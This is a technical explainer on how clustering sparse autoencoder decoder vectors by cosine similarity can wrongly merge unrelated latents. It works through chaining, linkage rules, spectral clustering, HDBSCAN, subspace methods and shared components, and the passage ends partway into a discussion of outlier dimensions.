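# False merges when sparse autoencoder decoder vectors are clustered by cosine similarity

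## What decoder clustering looks for, and what counts as a false merge

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of thousands or millions. Researchers who study language models often cluster these directions by how closely they align, hoping that each cluster covers one quantity the model represents, such as the day of the week. A false merge is a cluster of similar directions that don't all belong to one quantity.

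### From activations to decoder vectors

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. This vector has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small, an old model that is still a standard test case, and 4,096 in Mistral 7B.

An SAE works on these vectors in two steps. The encoder takes a residual-stream vector $x$ and computes an activation for each of the SAE's units, which go by the name of latents:

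$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either off or on by some positive amount. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. All the decoder vectors together form the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by minimising the average of

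$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with latent activation, so the SAE learns to reconstruct its input with few active latents. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents, and on an average token fewer than 300 were active. Other designs enforce sparsity with a fixed rule. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

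To compare two decoder vectors, researchers usually take their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It takes little compute because it uses only the SAE's weights and no text, but this is also its weakness. As *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out, a high value means that two latents write in similar directions, but it does not show whether they are ever active on the same tokens.

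Latents with similar decoder directions often have similar content. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a large collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, describes a group of 36 latents picked for their closeness to a single latent about historical disasters. All 36 concern wars, pandemics, natural disasters and similar events. But latents can share a theme without representing the same variable, and the paper warns that cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity of meaning.

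### Why one variable may occupy many latents

The case for clustering comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Suppose a model represents a variable as a position on a circle, as they found GPT-2 and Mistral 7B do for weekdays and months. Two latents could reconstruct the circle, since their decoder vectors can span the plane it lies in, but almost every point would need both latents active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

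Two perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1 can reconstruct the point halfway between them on the unit circle with an activation of about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. A third decoder vector pointing straight at that point can reconstruct it alone with an activation of 1. Using the third vector gives a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty adds up activations or counts active latents. An SAE with latents to spare should therefore place decoder vectors all around the circle and use a few neighbours to reconstruct any given point. Neighbours on the circle have high cosine similarity, so a clustering rule that links similar vectors will group them together.

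Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data points spread evenly over a circle. In an SAE with two latents, both were active on every point, and the offset $b$ shifted the circle because two latents that can only be positive reach at most a wedge of the plane. An SAE with ten latents had $b$ near zero and decoder vectors spread around the circle, with only some latents active on each point. If ten vectors are evenly spaced, neighbours are 36 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.81, while vectors on opposite sides have a cosine similarity of −1. A correct cluster can therefore contain pairs that point in opposite directions and are linked only through the vectors between them.

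Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the argument into theorems. One of them counts vectors. Let a feature fill some patch of directions in $d$ dimensions at distance $t$ from the origin, and let the SAE spend at most $k$ latents on it at a time. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, then reconstruction to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes a number of decoder vectors that grows at least as fast as

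$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

For a circle with one latent active at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error doubles the bound. The problem disappears once $k$ reaches $d$, because $d$ perpendicular vectors can then reconstruct everything.

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that, under a penalty on the sum of activations, adding a vector to a perpendicular basis can lower the loss even though the basis already reaches every point. With the best possible activations, the penalty shrinks each one by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of size $\lambda$ along every basis direction. A new unit vector along the diagonal has a dot product of $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ with that error, while switching it on adds only $\lambda$ per unit of activation to the penalty, so the loss falls. They note that the proof covers only this penalty with ideal activations and does not establish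 that TopK training ends in the same place.

A more worrying limit is that latents representing the same manifold may not have similar decoder vectors. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, repeated the circle experiment and saw the loss keep falling as the SAE covered the circle with dozens of ever closer latents. When they also let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping at roughly two per dimension, apparently one for each positive and each negative direction. In a plane that makes four vectors with pairwise cosine similarities of 0 or −1, so a rule that links similar vectors would never group them.

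Michaud and colleagues consider a varying radius more realistic, and the weekday and month circles of Engels and colleagues do vary in radius, which reflects a kind of intensity that is the strongest axis of variation in those clusters. Clustering still found those circles. The toy result doesn't rule out that real SAEs spread many similar vectors over one variable, but it means we can't assume they do.

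Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B represent continuous variables such as years and temperatures. An SAE could in theory span such a variable with a small fixed group of latents, or tile it with many latents that each respond to a small part of its range. They found a mixture of the two, with the variable spread over a large and partly redundant set of latents. They also raise an objection to the clustering argument that seems right. Latents that together span a variable may be nearly perpendicular, and latents that tile different parts of its range need not have similar decoder vectors. The latents for one variable are only sometimes highly similar.

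### When several dimensions make one feature

Calling a cluster wrong requires a standard for what belongs together, and Engels and colleagues provide one. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input in a subset of the possible inputs, and they call the feature active on that subset. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can divide it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions.

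The feature is *separable* if the parts are statistically independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

It is a *mixture* if its distribution consists of two pieces that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \qquad 0<w<1$$

$\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b=0$, so with probability $w$ only the $a$ part is present. The mixture condition is meant to detect parts that never occur together. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

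The paper's example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of place names. Both are present whenever the text mentions a place, but knowing one barely helps to guess the other. Real places would meet this condition only loosely, since cities are concentrated in certain regions. By this definition, a model's two-dimensional map of the world is two one-dimensional features.

A dog's breed is an example of a mixture if each breed has its own direction. A token that names a poodle has a nonzero value along the poodle direction and zero along all the others, so breed can be split into separate features that never occur together.

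Weekdays exclude one another just as breeds do, but the two differ in how many dimensions their values share. If each of seven breeds has its own direction, the poodle coordinate is zero for six of the seven. If seven weekdays are spaced equally around a circle in a plane, no straight line passes through more than two of them, so no coordinate in that plane is zero for most of the days. Seven exact points would still count as a mixture under the literal definition, because a line through any two of them carries two sevenths of the probability. Engels and colleagues expect real data to satisfy neither condition exactly, so they use graded numerical versions of both.

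The definition is purely statistical. Latitude and longitude would count as two features even if a model used them together in one calculation, such as judging whether two cities are close. Engels and colleagues list as a limitation that the definition doesn't account for what happens when someone intervenes on the representation.

### False merges, false splits and their lookalikes

Engels and colleagues model the residual stream as a sum of many irreducible features, each in its own small subspace and nearly perpendicular to the others. If each latent corresponds to one of those features, clustering can make two kinds of error. A false merge is a cluster that contains latents for two or more irreducible features. A false split occurs when latents for the same irreducible feature end up in different clusters. One-dimensional features count as irreducible here because they can't be divided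 further.

By this standard a cluster of dog-breed latents is a false merge, even though "dog breeds" would be a good label for it, because the clustering is meant to find variables that need several dimensions, and a list of related topics is not such a variable. Real latents also don't fit the definition cleanly. Michaud and colleagues assume in their model that each latent serves a single feature, but they say that their assumptions are violated in practice. Nobody has a list of the true features of a working language model, so outside artificial data, any judgment that a cluster is a false merge rests on indirect evidence.

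The confusion arises most easily with position in a text, because latents that respond to position can form a correct cluster. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters since the last break. Using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, they found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with usually two active at a time. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a single twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. When they replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model's line-break prediction changed accordingly. A cluster of these ten latents would be correct, because together they cover the range of a single variable,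 character count.

Suppose one latent is active on legal terms and another on cooking ingredients, but both are active mostly near the start of a document, and both decoder vectors contain the direction that the model uses for "near the start". Their cosine similarity may be high because of this shared component. A cluster that joins them is a false merge. Removing the position direction would leave almost nothing of the character counters, but it would leave this pair with a legal vector and a culinary vector that are unrelated to each other. Such overlap need not be unusual. In a toy model described in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the residual stream carried the signals of several separate components of the data along shared directions.

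Presenting a cluster of near-duplicate latents as a multidimensional feature is a different sort of mistake. An SAE sometimes learns two or more latents with almost the same decoder vector, all representing a single one-dimensional feature. These latents belong in one cluster, but the cluster is not a multidimensional feature because its decoder vectors lie nearly along one line.

Michaud and colleagues found that in some SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they investigated further, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning that they had not been active once in over 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving latents responded to single digits or single letters. They have no explanation for this, though they wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile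 some underlying variable and then lost the surplus latents. They also found many very close pairs in an SAE for an image model, which may be duplicates. High cosine similarity alone does not show whether an SAE has tiled a circle finely or learned one direction twice.

### What follows from a wrong cluster

Researchers go on to analyze the cluster as a unit. Engels and colleagues run the SAE over a large body of text, switch off every latent outside the cluster, drop the inputs on which no member is active, and plot what remains along its main axes of variation. Any latent that was wrongly merged into the cluster therefore affects the plot, and the plot can look structured even when the latents are unrelated. Three unrelated latents that are never active together produce a neat figure with three arms, and a component that all members share can dominate the first axis.

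Labels come next, and a person or a language model asked to name a cluster will usually find some description that fits.

The last step is intervention, where a mistake does the most harm. Engels and colleagues used the plane from their weekday cluster in Mistral 7B to alter the model's state on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the state to the point for another weekday, replaced everything outside the plane with an average, and measured how far the model's score for the original answer fell relative to its score for the new one. At layer 8, the average difference was −2.01, against −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the model's activations on these prompts (lower means a stronger effect). When they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the cluster plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect (0.029).

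This is good evidence that the weekday cluster picked out something the model uses. If the cluster had mixed weekdays with an unrelated variable, the plane could have tilted towards that variable, and the same intervention would then have changed both while being labelled as a change to weekdays alone. A false split is harder to notice because half a circle plots as an arc or a blob, which someone reviewing the plots would pass over.

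## How each clustering rule can join unrelated latents

A clustering rule turns a table of pairwise similarities into groups. Two rules can produce very different groups from the same table, so the choice of rule can itself cause false merges.

### Thresholded graphs and chaining

In their theoretical case for clustering, Engels and colleagues link every pair of latents and weight each link by the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors. They then delete the links below a threshold τ. The clusters are the connected components of the remaining graph, so two latents share a cluster whenever a path of remaining links connects them.

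The path can have many steps, and the latents at its ends may have nothing in common. For example, three decoder vectors might lie in a plane at 0, 50 and 100 degrees, with τ set to 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Adjacent vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.64, so both pairs are linked. The first and third have a cosine similarity of −0.17, but chaining puts them in the same cluster because both are linked to the second. Each additional vector can be up to 60 degrees from the previous one, so a long enough chain can connect any two directions.

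An ordinary latent can link two unrelated ones. Suppose one latent responds to weekdays and another to city names, and their decoder vectors are perpendicular. A third latent responds to the datelines of news reports, which contain both. If the dateline vector is an equal mixture of the other two, it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. More generally, an equal mixture of $n$ perpendicular unit vectors has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, so at τ = 0.5 a single latent can join up to four mutually perpendicular ones.

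The risk also grows with cluster size, because a single link is enough to merge two clusters. Two groups of ten latents have 100 pairs between them. If each pair had a 1% chance of exceeding τ for some irrelevant reason, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such link would be 63%. With two groups of thirty, such a link would be practically certain.

Chance alone won't produce those links. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so 0.5 is about 14 standard deviations above the mean. Two unrelated latents that reach it must have something in common, even if it isn't the variable the researcher is looking for.

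Some evidence suggests that individual links are usually sound. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares latents from two small GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity and activation similarity agreed closely (R² = 0.87). This result may not hold within a single SAE, where the sparsity penalty discourages similar latents from being active on the same tokens. Sound links can also still join unrelated latents through a chain. The dateline latent overlaps with both of its neighbours, but weekdays and cities are different variables.

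### Why a circle needs chaining

Forbidding chains can split a correct cluster. For example, seven latents, one for each day of the week, might have decoder vectors spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring days are then 51.4 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The similarity is −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart. At τ = 0.5, each day links only to the day before and the day after, and these seven links form a ring that joins the whole week into one cluster.

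Neighboring vectors in this ring have a cosine similarity of 0.62, slightly below the 0.64 in the three-vector chain above. Any threshold τ low enough to put all the weekdays in one cluster therefore also merges that chain. Adjusting τ cannot fix this, because part of the weekday ring and a chain of unrelated latents can have the same angles between their vectors.

Unlike a simple chain, a ring stays connected when one link is missing. At τ = 0.5, it splits only if at least two gaps between neighboring vectors exceed 60 degrees. With fewer than six evenly spaced vectors, every gap exceeds 60 degrees, so no vectors are linked.

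These figures are for a flat circle. The weekday clusters in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B also have an intensity direction, and if all seven decoder vectors have weight on it, they are closer together. With as much weight on that direction as in the plane of the circle, the most distant days would have a cosine similarity of 0.05 instead of −0.90. That is still far below 0.5, so the cluster would depend on chaining.

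### Keeping only the nearest neighbours

For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues used a variant of the rule, partly because a dictionary of 65,536 latents has more than two billion pairs. They linked each latent to its $k = 2$ most similar latents, treated the links as undirected, removed those with similarity below τ, and used the connected components as clusters.

Every link this variant keeps is also in the full thresholded graph, so it can split the simple rule's clusters but never join them. This makes some false merges less likely, but the dateline latent can still cause one. A weekday latent's two arrows will probably lead to other weekdays, and a city latent's to other cities. But if the dateline latent's two arrows lead to a weekday and a city, the two families merge, because an arrow in one direction is enough to form a link. A stricter version that kept a link only when arrows ran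 in both directions would prevent this merge.

A latent with no relatives still has arrows to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and only the threshold τ can prevent these from becoming links. How often this matters depends on how similar real latents are to their nearest neighbours. Michaud and colleagues measured this similarity for each decoder vector in several SAEs and found values well above those of random vectors, though rarely extreme. In SAEs like these, whether a latent keeps any links can depend heavily on τ.

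Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If an SAE has three almost identical latents for each day of the week and $k=2$, each latent's two arrows point to the other two latents for the same day. No arrow connects different days, so the week splits into seven clusters even though neighbouring days are similar enough to pass the threshold.

### Single, average and complete linkage

Agglomerative clustering starts with every latent in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. The order of the merges forms a tree. To get clusters from it, a researcher cuts the tree at τ, which amounts to stopping once no two clusters have a similarity of at least τ. What remains is to define the similarity of two clusters $A$ and $B$, and the three usual definitions are

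$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{\text{single}}(A,B) &= \max_{i\in A,\,j\in B}\cos(d_i,d_j)\\
s_{\text{average}}(A,B) &= \frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{i\in A,\,j\in B}\cos(d_i,d_j)\\
s_{\text{complete}}(A,B) &= \min_{i\in A,\,j\in B}\cos(d_i,d_j)
\end{aligned}
$$

Single linkage with a cut at τ gives exactly the connected components of the thresholded graph, where two latents are linked if their cosine similarity is at least τ. While two linked latents are in different clusters, those clusters have a single-linkage similarity of at least τ, so merging continues. When it stops, any two linked latents share a cluster, and so do any two latents connected by a path of links. Conversely, each merge joins two clusters with a link between them, so no merge joins latents from different components.

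Engels and colleagues name single linkage as a likely improvement on their nearest-neighbour method. Because of this equivalence, single linkage at the same τ would restore every link that the nearest-neighbour step had dropped, so the clusters could only stay the same or grow. Single linkage does not protect against chaining, but it might still be useful in practice because its tree records the clusters for all thresholds.

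Complete linkage merges two clusters only if every pair of vectors between them has a similarity of at least τ, so the vector at 100 degrees can never join the one at 0 degrees. The same rule also splits up the days of the week. At τ = 0.5, two neighbouring days can merge, but adding any third day would bring in a pair with a similarity of −0.22 or lower. Seven evenly spaced days therefore become three pairs and one day on its own.

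Average linkage also fails to keep the seven days together when they lie on a flat circle. The average similarity between a pair of neighbouring days and the next day is 0.20, the mean of 0.62 and −0.22, so at τ = 0.5 the result is again three pairs and a single day. Lowering τ enough to join all seven days would also merge unrelated latents, whose cosine similarity is around 0. The seven vectors add up to zero, so whenever they are split into two groups, the average similarity between the groups is negative. The last merge, which joins three days with four, happens at about −0.42.

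Complete and average linkage can also produce false merges. If the decoder vectors of a legal latent and a cooking latent share a strong component, their direct similarity can exceed τ, and complete linkage then joins them as readily as single linkage does. Average linkage is unlikely to merge two large clusters because of one highly similar pair, but it can merge them when all the pairs between them are moderately similar.

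### Do separate clusters span separate subspaces?

Engels and colleagues write that the spaces spanned by the thresholded graph's clusters are "approximately T-orthogonal by construction", where T is their name for τ. They call two subspaces τ-orthogonal if no unit vector in one has a dot product above τ, in absolute value, with any unit vector in the other. They argue that this holds because vectors from different clusters are not linked and so have a similarity below τ.

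That reasoning fails for combinations of vectors. Let $a$ and $b$ be unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so that they form a cluster at τ = 0.5, and let $c$ have a cosine similarity of 0.49 with each. There is no link to $c$, which stays outside. But the plane of $a$ and $b$ also contains the direction halfway between them, and the projection of $c$ onto it has length

$$\frac{c\cdot(a+b)}{\|a+b\|}=\frac{0.49+0.49}{\sqrt{3}}\approx 0.57$$

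Here the excess over τ is small, and "approximately" might allow for it, but chaining makes the excess much larger. For example, a unit vector that is an equal mixture of four perpendicular unit vectors has a similarity of 0.5 with each of them and joins all five into one cluster. An outside unit vector can have a similarity of 0.49 with two of the four and −0.49 with the other two. Its similarity with the mixture is then 0, so it has no link to any member of the cluster. Yet it lies almost entirely in the space the cluster spans, since its projection onto that space has length 0.98.

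Even a randomly chosen vector can overlap considerably with the space spanned by a large cluster. The largest clusters that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B had about 1,000 latents. If those latents spanned 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector would have a projection of length about 0.49 onto their space, although its cosine similarity with each latent would be close to zero.

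The definition of τ-orthogonality uses absolute values, but the rule deletes every link below τ, including strongly negative ones, so two exactly opposite vectors can end up in different clusters even though they span the same line.

An appendix to the paper does prove a bound for subspaces. If all the vectors are δ-orthogonal to one another, then groups of up to $m$ of them span subspaces that are nearly perpendicular, with dot products of at most

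$$\frac{\delta m}{1-\delta m}$$

That theorem is meant to count how many such subspaces fit into a space of a given dimension, and it doesn't support the claim about clusters. It also requires small dot products within each group, whereas the vectors in a cluster have large ones. And at δ = 0.5, the formula's denominator is zero even for groups of just two.

A cosine similarity threshold separates individual latents, but the clusters' subspaces can still overlap. Editing a model's activations along one cluster's subspace may also change what the latents in another cluster represent.

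### Spectral clustering and the weight of the background

Spectral clustering looks at the whole table of similarities at once. Let $S$ be the matrix of similarities between all latents and $D$ a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $S$. The usual procedure forms the normalised Laplacian

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,S\,D^{-1/2}$$

and computes the eigenvectors that belong to its $k$ smallest eigenvalues. Each latent then has $k$ coordinates, its entries in those eigenvectors. A second algorithm, k-means, sorts the latents by these coordinates into $k$ clusters, alternating between assigning each latent to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its latents.

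In the ideal case, where similarities are zero between groups and positive within them, the eigenvectors would give latents in the same group the same coordinates up to scale, and k-means could easily find the groups. *Learning Generative Models of Similarity Matrices* (2012) states that the eigenvectors identify the clusters if the data are well separated. The procedure can also be understood as a search for a good cut. *Computing Word Classes Using Spectral Clustering* (2018) describes a version that tries to divide a graph so that little of each group's total similarity crosses the boundary. Finding the best division is computationally infeasible for large graphs, so the eigenvectors are used to approximate it.

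One stray link has little influence because the cut adds up all the links between two groups. If two groups of ten have internal similarities of 1 and a single link of 1 between them, that link makes up only about 1% of each group's total weight. A thresholded graph would merge the two groups, but spectral clustering would almost certainly keep them apart.

Spectral clustering has a different weakness because its last step assigns every latent to one of $k$ clusters. The documentation for MathWorks' MATLAB function *spectralcluster* describes the output as a cluster number for each observation. A thresholded graph can leave a latent on its own, but spectral clustering does so only if one of the $k$ clusters happens to have a single member. If a dictionary held 5,000 latents with no relatives and a researcher asked for 1,000 clusters, at least 4,000 of those latents would share a cluster with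 something unrelated.

Engels and colleagues asked for 1,000 clusters when they ran spectral clustering on roughly 25,000 GPT-2 latents. They hypothesize that the residual stream holds far more irreducible features than its 768 dimensions. If the dictionary represents more than 1,000 of those features, a run with 1,000 clusters must contain false merges, whatever the similarities are. An arbitrary cluster from such a run therefore deserves little trust. This doesn't undermine the weekday, month and year circles from their run, because they identified those by looking at the plots.

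The choice of similarity can also make a true group hard to distinguish from a random one. A common way to turn the angle θ between two vectors into a similarity is $1-\theta/\pi$, which is 1 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. In a dictionary of 25,000 latents, where most pairs are close to perpendicular, each latent has a total similarity of about 12,500 with unrelated latents. Ten true neighbours can add at most 10. For a perfect group of eleven identical latents, 99.92% of the members' total similarity would be with latents outside the group, compared with 99.96% for eleven latents picked at random.

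A constant added to every similarity does limited harm in spectral clustering, because it mostly affects the first eigenvector, which k-means can't use to tell latents apart anyway. The later eigenvectors reflect departures from the constant, but they may not separate a small group of latents, because the group's direction can rank behind any direction on which thousands of latents have some weight.

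The Gaussian similarity in *Computing Word Classes Using Spectral Clustering* behaves differently:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|s_i-s_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The Gaussian weight between two points, exp(−d²/2σ²), falls towards zero as the distance d between them grows, and it falls faster when σ is smaller. For unit vectors with σ = 0.3, ten neighbours at an angle of 36 degrees have a total weight of about 1.2, while 25,000 perpendicular vectors have a total of about 0.37. A small σ therefore acts much like a soft threshold.

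It isn't clear which of these situations applies to the GPT-2 run. Engels and colleagues call their measure "pairwise angular similarities" and give no formula, but one of their results is evidence against $1-\theta/\pi$. They trained an SAE on artificial data made of two circles in perpendicular planes, and spectral clustering with two clusters separated the latents of the two planes exactly. If the latents were spread evenly around both circles, the average angle would be 90 degrees both within a plane and between the planes. With $1-\theta/\pi$, the average similarity would then be 0.5 in both cases, and the method should have split a circle instead of separating the two. A measure that ignores the sign of the cosine would explain the result.

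Such a measure would give exactly perpendicular vectors a similarity of 0, but real vectors are only nearly perpendicular. If the measure is $1-2\theta/\pi$, where θ is the angle between the two lines, random directions in 768 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.018. Over 25,000 latents, that adds up to roughly 460, still far more than ten neighbours can contribute.

### HDBSCAN and the option of leaving latents out

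HDBSCAN is based on single linkage, but it corrects distances for how crowded a region is and can leave points out as noise. For each latent, it finds the distance to the $m$-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance. It then replaces the distance between two latents with the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances, and builds a single-linkage tree from the result. It keeps the branches that have at least a minimum number of members and persist over a wide range of distances, instead of cutting the tree at one fixed distance.

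HDBSCAN's core-distance correction reduces merging through thin chains of latents. A lone dateline latent between a dense group of weekdays and a dense group of cities has few close neighbours, so its core distance is large and it joins both groups late, if at all. But if the SAE has learned many closely related dateline latents, the region between the groups is also dense, so the correction has little effect and HDBSCAN can still chain the weekdays and cities together.

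Setting $m$ too high can stop HDBSCAN from grouping latents that lie on a circle. On the flat week, every day has two neighbours at 51.4 degrees, and the third-nearest day is 102.9 degrees away. With $m=2$ (not counting the latent itself), the ring joins at 51.4 degrees. With $m=3$, it can't join until 102.9 degrees, which is further than the distance between unrelated latents, so HDBSCAN would probably treat the days as noise or merge them into a much larger group.

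### Subspace clustering and opposite vectors

All of these rules measure how close two vectors are. The alternative is to group vectors that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, which is closer to the idea of a multidimensional feature. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* does this for Gemma 2 9B by applying k-subspace clustering to unit-length decoder vectors. The algorithm resembles k-means, with subspaces in place of centres. It assigns each vector to the subspace on which it has the largest projection, refits each subspace to its vectors, and repeats. It starts from a set of decoder directions that are as spread out as possible, which gave much better convergence than a random start.

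This rule works well for the seven day-of-the-week vectors because they all lie in one plane, and the rule doesn't depend on their pairwise similarities. It can also recover groups that cosine links miss. For example, Bhalla and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular latents may together span a single variable.

But a subspace can also fit unrelated latents. Any three vectors lie exactly in some three-dimensional subspace, so fitting one to three latents is no evidence that they are related. A good fit to a larger group is better evidence, but the group can still include unrelated latents if the subspace has more dimensions than it needs. For example, if the algorithm allows three dimensions and the weekday latents need only two, near-duplicate latents for an unrelated topic can fit along the third without adding any error. Like spectral clustering, the algorithm also assigns every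 latent to a cluster.

Subspace methods also differ from cosine rules in how they treat opposite vectors. A subspace method treats them as belonging together because they lie on the same line. A thresholded graph never links them directly, complete linkage never joins them at a positive τ, and $1-\theta/\pi$ gives them less weight than perpendicular vectors. Dalili and Mahdavi define the angle between two directions using the absolute value of the dot product, so the angle between opposite vectors is zero.

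Treating each decoder vector as a one-dimensional subspace, which ignores its sign, is sometimes correct. Because activations can't be negative, a quantity with two directions, such as warmer and colder, may need two latents with opposite decoder vectors. A rule that uses signed cosine similarity would wrongly separate them. But ignoring the sign also links unrelated latents whose cosine similarity is strongly negative. If strongly negative similarities between unrelated latents are as common as strongly positive ones, this doubles the number of false links at a given threshold.

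Either treatment can be correct for the same set of decoder vectors. Four vectors at right angles in a plane could be the efficient solution that Michaud and colleagues found for a circle with a varying radius, in which case all four represent one variable. They could also represent two unrelated quantities, with one latent for each direction of each quantity. The cosine similarities are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the latents' activations on real text.

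## How shared components and outlier dimensions raise cosine similarity

Some false merges come from chaining. Others would happen under any clustering rule, because the decoder vectors of two unrelated latents share a component large enough to make them point in similar directions.

### What chance can produce

The cosine similarity between random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is only 0.016, so τ = 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 14 in GPT-2.

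A dictionary has so many pairs of latents that the highest cosine similarities matter more than the average. The roughly 25,000 GPT-2 latents that Engels and colleagues clustered form about 310 million pairs. If their directions were random, the most similar pair would have a cosine similarity of about 0.21, far below 0.5. For Mistral's larger dictionary, the maximum would be even lower, about 0.10, because the extra dimensions reduce it more than the extra pairs raise it.

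### A component that every latent shares

Suppose that every decoder vector has length 1 and has a fraction $s$ of its squared length on a common direction $u$. Then

$$d_i=\sqrt{s}\,u+\sqrt{1-s}\;e_i$$

where $e_i$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $u$ that holds everything specific to latent $i$. In the dot product of two such vectors the cross terms vanish, which leaves

$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=s+(1-s)\,r,\qquad r=e_i\cdot e_j$$

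With $s$ = 0.45 and $r$ = 0.1, the cosine similarity is 0.45 + 0.055 = 0.505, just enough to link the two latents at τ = 0.5. Without the common direction, they would be 84 degrees apart.

The effect sets in abruptly. The table below is for 25,000 latents in 768 dimensions with random remainders $e_i$, so every link is false.

| Shared fraction $s$ | Remainder similarity $r$ needed to reach 0.5 | False links per latent |
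|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.42 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| 0.45 | 0.09 | about 150 |
| 0.50 | 0 | about 12,500 |

In a random graph, a large connected component appears once the average node has more than one link. In this example, that happens between $s$ = 0.40 and $s$ = 0.42, and by $s$ = 0.45 chaining has merged nearly the whole dictionary into one cluster.

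A researcher would notice this problem, and it is simple to correct if $s$ is the same for every latent. Total similarity then increases linearly with $r$, so the ranking of pairs doesn't change. Each latent keeps its nearest neighbours, and single, average and complete linkage all merge clusters in the same order. Cutting the full similarities at τ is the same as cutting the remainders at $(\tau-s)/(1-s)$. For an effective threshold of 0.5 when $s = 0.45$, a researcher can set τ to 0.725.

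### A component that only some latents share

If the fractions differ, the formula becomes

$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\pm\sqrt{s_i s_j}+\sqrt{(1-s_i)(1-s_j)}\;r$$

The sign is positive if both vectors point the same way along $u$ and negative if they point opposite ways. In this case, the order of the neighbours can change.

Suppose the legal and cooking latents from the earlier example each have 45% of their squared length on the direction for "near the start of the document", and their remainders have a cosine similarity of 0.1. A second legal latent has no weight on that direction and a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the first legal latent's remainder. The first legal latent then has a similarity of 0.505 with the cooking latent, but only $\sqrt{0.55}\times 0.55\approx 0.41$ with the second legal latent. At τ = 0.5, clustering falsely merges the first legal latent with the cooking latent and falsely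 splits the two legal latents. No threshold fixes both errors, because any value low enough to link the two legal latents also links the first one to the cooking latent.

### Outlier dimensions in the activations

Outlier dimensions are an obvious candidate for a shared component in language models. These are a few coordinates of the residual stream that, in many models, take values far larger than all the others. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) gives an extreme example from the final layer of XLNet, an older model. One coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

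Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so it can be split into the contribution of each one:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

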